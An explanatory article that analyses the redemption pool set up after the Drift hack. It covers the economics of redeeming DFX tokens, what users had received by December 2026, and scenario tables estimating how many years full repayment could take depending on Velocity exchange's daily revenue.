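When redemptions opened on 1 October, the pool held 3.11 million USDT and about 299.5 million DFX were outstanding. Adrian (2026) calculated for Coinspeaker that a user who had lost $1,000 could exchange 1,000 DFX for about 10.40 USDT.

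Drift had planned to wait until the pool passed $5 million before opening it. Arca estimated that a user would have received 1.7 cents per dollar at that point. Opening early meant a smaller payment, but users didn't have to take it.

When a user redeems DFX, the program permanently destroys the tokens, and the user has no claim on money that reaches the pool later. Redemptions don't immediately change the price for everyone else, because the pool and the number of tokens shrink in the same proportion. The remaining holders benefit when new money arrives, because fewer tokens share it.

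The table shows what would happen if $30 million arrived after the opening.

| | Nobody redeems early | Half of all DFX is redeemed at the opening price |
|---|---|---|
| Pool after redemptions | $3.11 million | $1.56 million |
| Outstanding DFX | 299.5 million | 149.75 million |
| Price after redemptions | 1.04 cents | 1.04 cents |
| Pool after $30 million arrives | $33.11 million | $31.56 million |
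| Value of 1,000 DFX | $111 | $211 |

Someone who redeemed 1,000 DFX at the start would have $10.40 in either case.

According to Adrian, the Foundation says the redemption price should never fall. If so, users can wait and get at least the opening price. The main reasons to redeem now would be needing the cash or worrying about a problem with the pool, such as another hack.

Users can also sell DFX, for example on Raydium. Anyone who buys it can redeem it, which should keep the market price from falling far below the redemption price. If DFX sold for half a cent, a trader could buy it and immediately redeem it for about a cent. A buyer might pay more than the redemption price in the hope of later payments, so it makes sense to check the market before redeeming.

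Users have until the end of 2027 to claim their tokens. The Foundation will then destroy any unclaimed DFX, which raises the price at once because no money leaves the pool. If a tenth of the tokens went unclaimed, the price would rise by about 11%.

Payments into the pool are due to stop once they total about $295.4 million. Drift said holders could then redeem their tokens for at least a dollar each. But with 299.5 million DFX and no early redemptions, each token would be worth only 98.6 cents. Holders would have to redeem about 4.1 million DFX at the opening price to bring the rest up to a dollar. If they redeemed half of all the tokens at that price, the rest would eventually be worth about $1.96 each. Some of that gain could go to speculators who bought tokens cheaply from victims.

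According to SolanaFloor, some users criticized the plan in May because they disliked being given a token, while others were relieved that they might get anything back.

### What users had received by December

By 2 October, users had redeemed about 0.07% of all DFX, for payouts worth less than 0.001% of the total losses. Most of the pool's money was still available for other users to claim.

A public dashboard shows the pool's balance, but news outlets do not appear to have reported a later figure as of early December 2026. There also appear to be no published reports of a market price for DFX, Velocity's total trading volume, or any payment by Tether or the other partners.

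Tether's contribution depends on the previous quarter's revenue, and Velocity was open to everyone for only ten days of the third quarter, so the lack of a payment in early October doesn't show that Tether had broken its promise. The first quarter that could produce a substantial match ends on 31 December.

Velocity's own first payment was 31 USDT, which implies about $52 of net revenue. Velocity keeps 70% of trading fees as net revenue and splits the rest equally between its insurance fund and its automated market maker, so the fees would have been about $74.

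According to a September 2025 snapshot of DefiLlama's *Derivatives Protocols on Solana*, Drift had handled $2.9 billion of perpetual futures in a week and collected about $535,000 in fees, or roughly 1.8 cents for every $100 traded. At that rate, $74 in fees would mean about $400,000 of trading, around a thousandth of Drift's daily average that week. This is a rough estimate, since Velocity's fees may be different and its first payment may not have covered a full day.

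### How long full repayment could take

The time to full repayment depends mostly on Velocity's revenue. The table assumes that revenue stays constant, the pool starts with $3.11 million, and payments continue until they total $295.4 million.

The pool receives 60% of the first $30,000 of net revenue each day and 90% of anything above $100,000. For revenue between those amounts, the table uses an assumed rate of 75%.

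The last column adds optimistic assumptions about outside help. It assumes that the partners pay their full $20 million, the authorities release the $9.2 million in frozen funds, Tether matches each dollar from revenue until it has paid $107.5 million, and Tether doesn't ask for its loan back until users have been repaid.

| Net revenue per day | Paid to the pool per year | Time with revenue alone | Time with outside help |
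|---|---|---|---|
| $52, as implied by the first payment | $11,000 | About 26,000 years | About 14,000 years |
| $5,000 | $1.1 million | 267 years | 142 years |
| $30,000 | $6.6 million | 44 years | 24 years |
| $52,000, Drift's average in 2025 | $12.6 million | 23 years | 12 years |
| $78,000, Drift's average over a month in the 2025 snapshot | $19.7 million | 15 years | 8 years |
| $100,000 | $25.7 million | 11 years | 6 years |

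If Velocity's annual revenue matches Drift's in 2025, repayment with outside help would take about 12 years. This is longer than the nearly eight years DL News estimated because Velocity keeps part of its revenue and $20 million goes to market makers.

Even that would require a large recovery in trading. To earn $52,000 a day in net revenue at Drift's old fee rate, Velocity would need about $400 million of daily trading, close to what Drift handled in that week of 2025. Velocity has fewer products and less money to attract traders than Drift had, and it must regain their trust after the recent theft.

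Velocity closed deposits and new accounts on 31 October, 40 days after opening to everyone, to keep money stolen from Binance off the exchange. In late November it had still given no date for reopening them. Until it does, the revenue meant to repay Drift's users can come only from people who already have money on the exchange.
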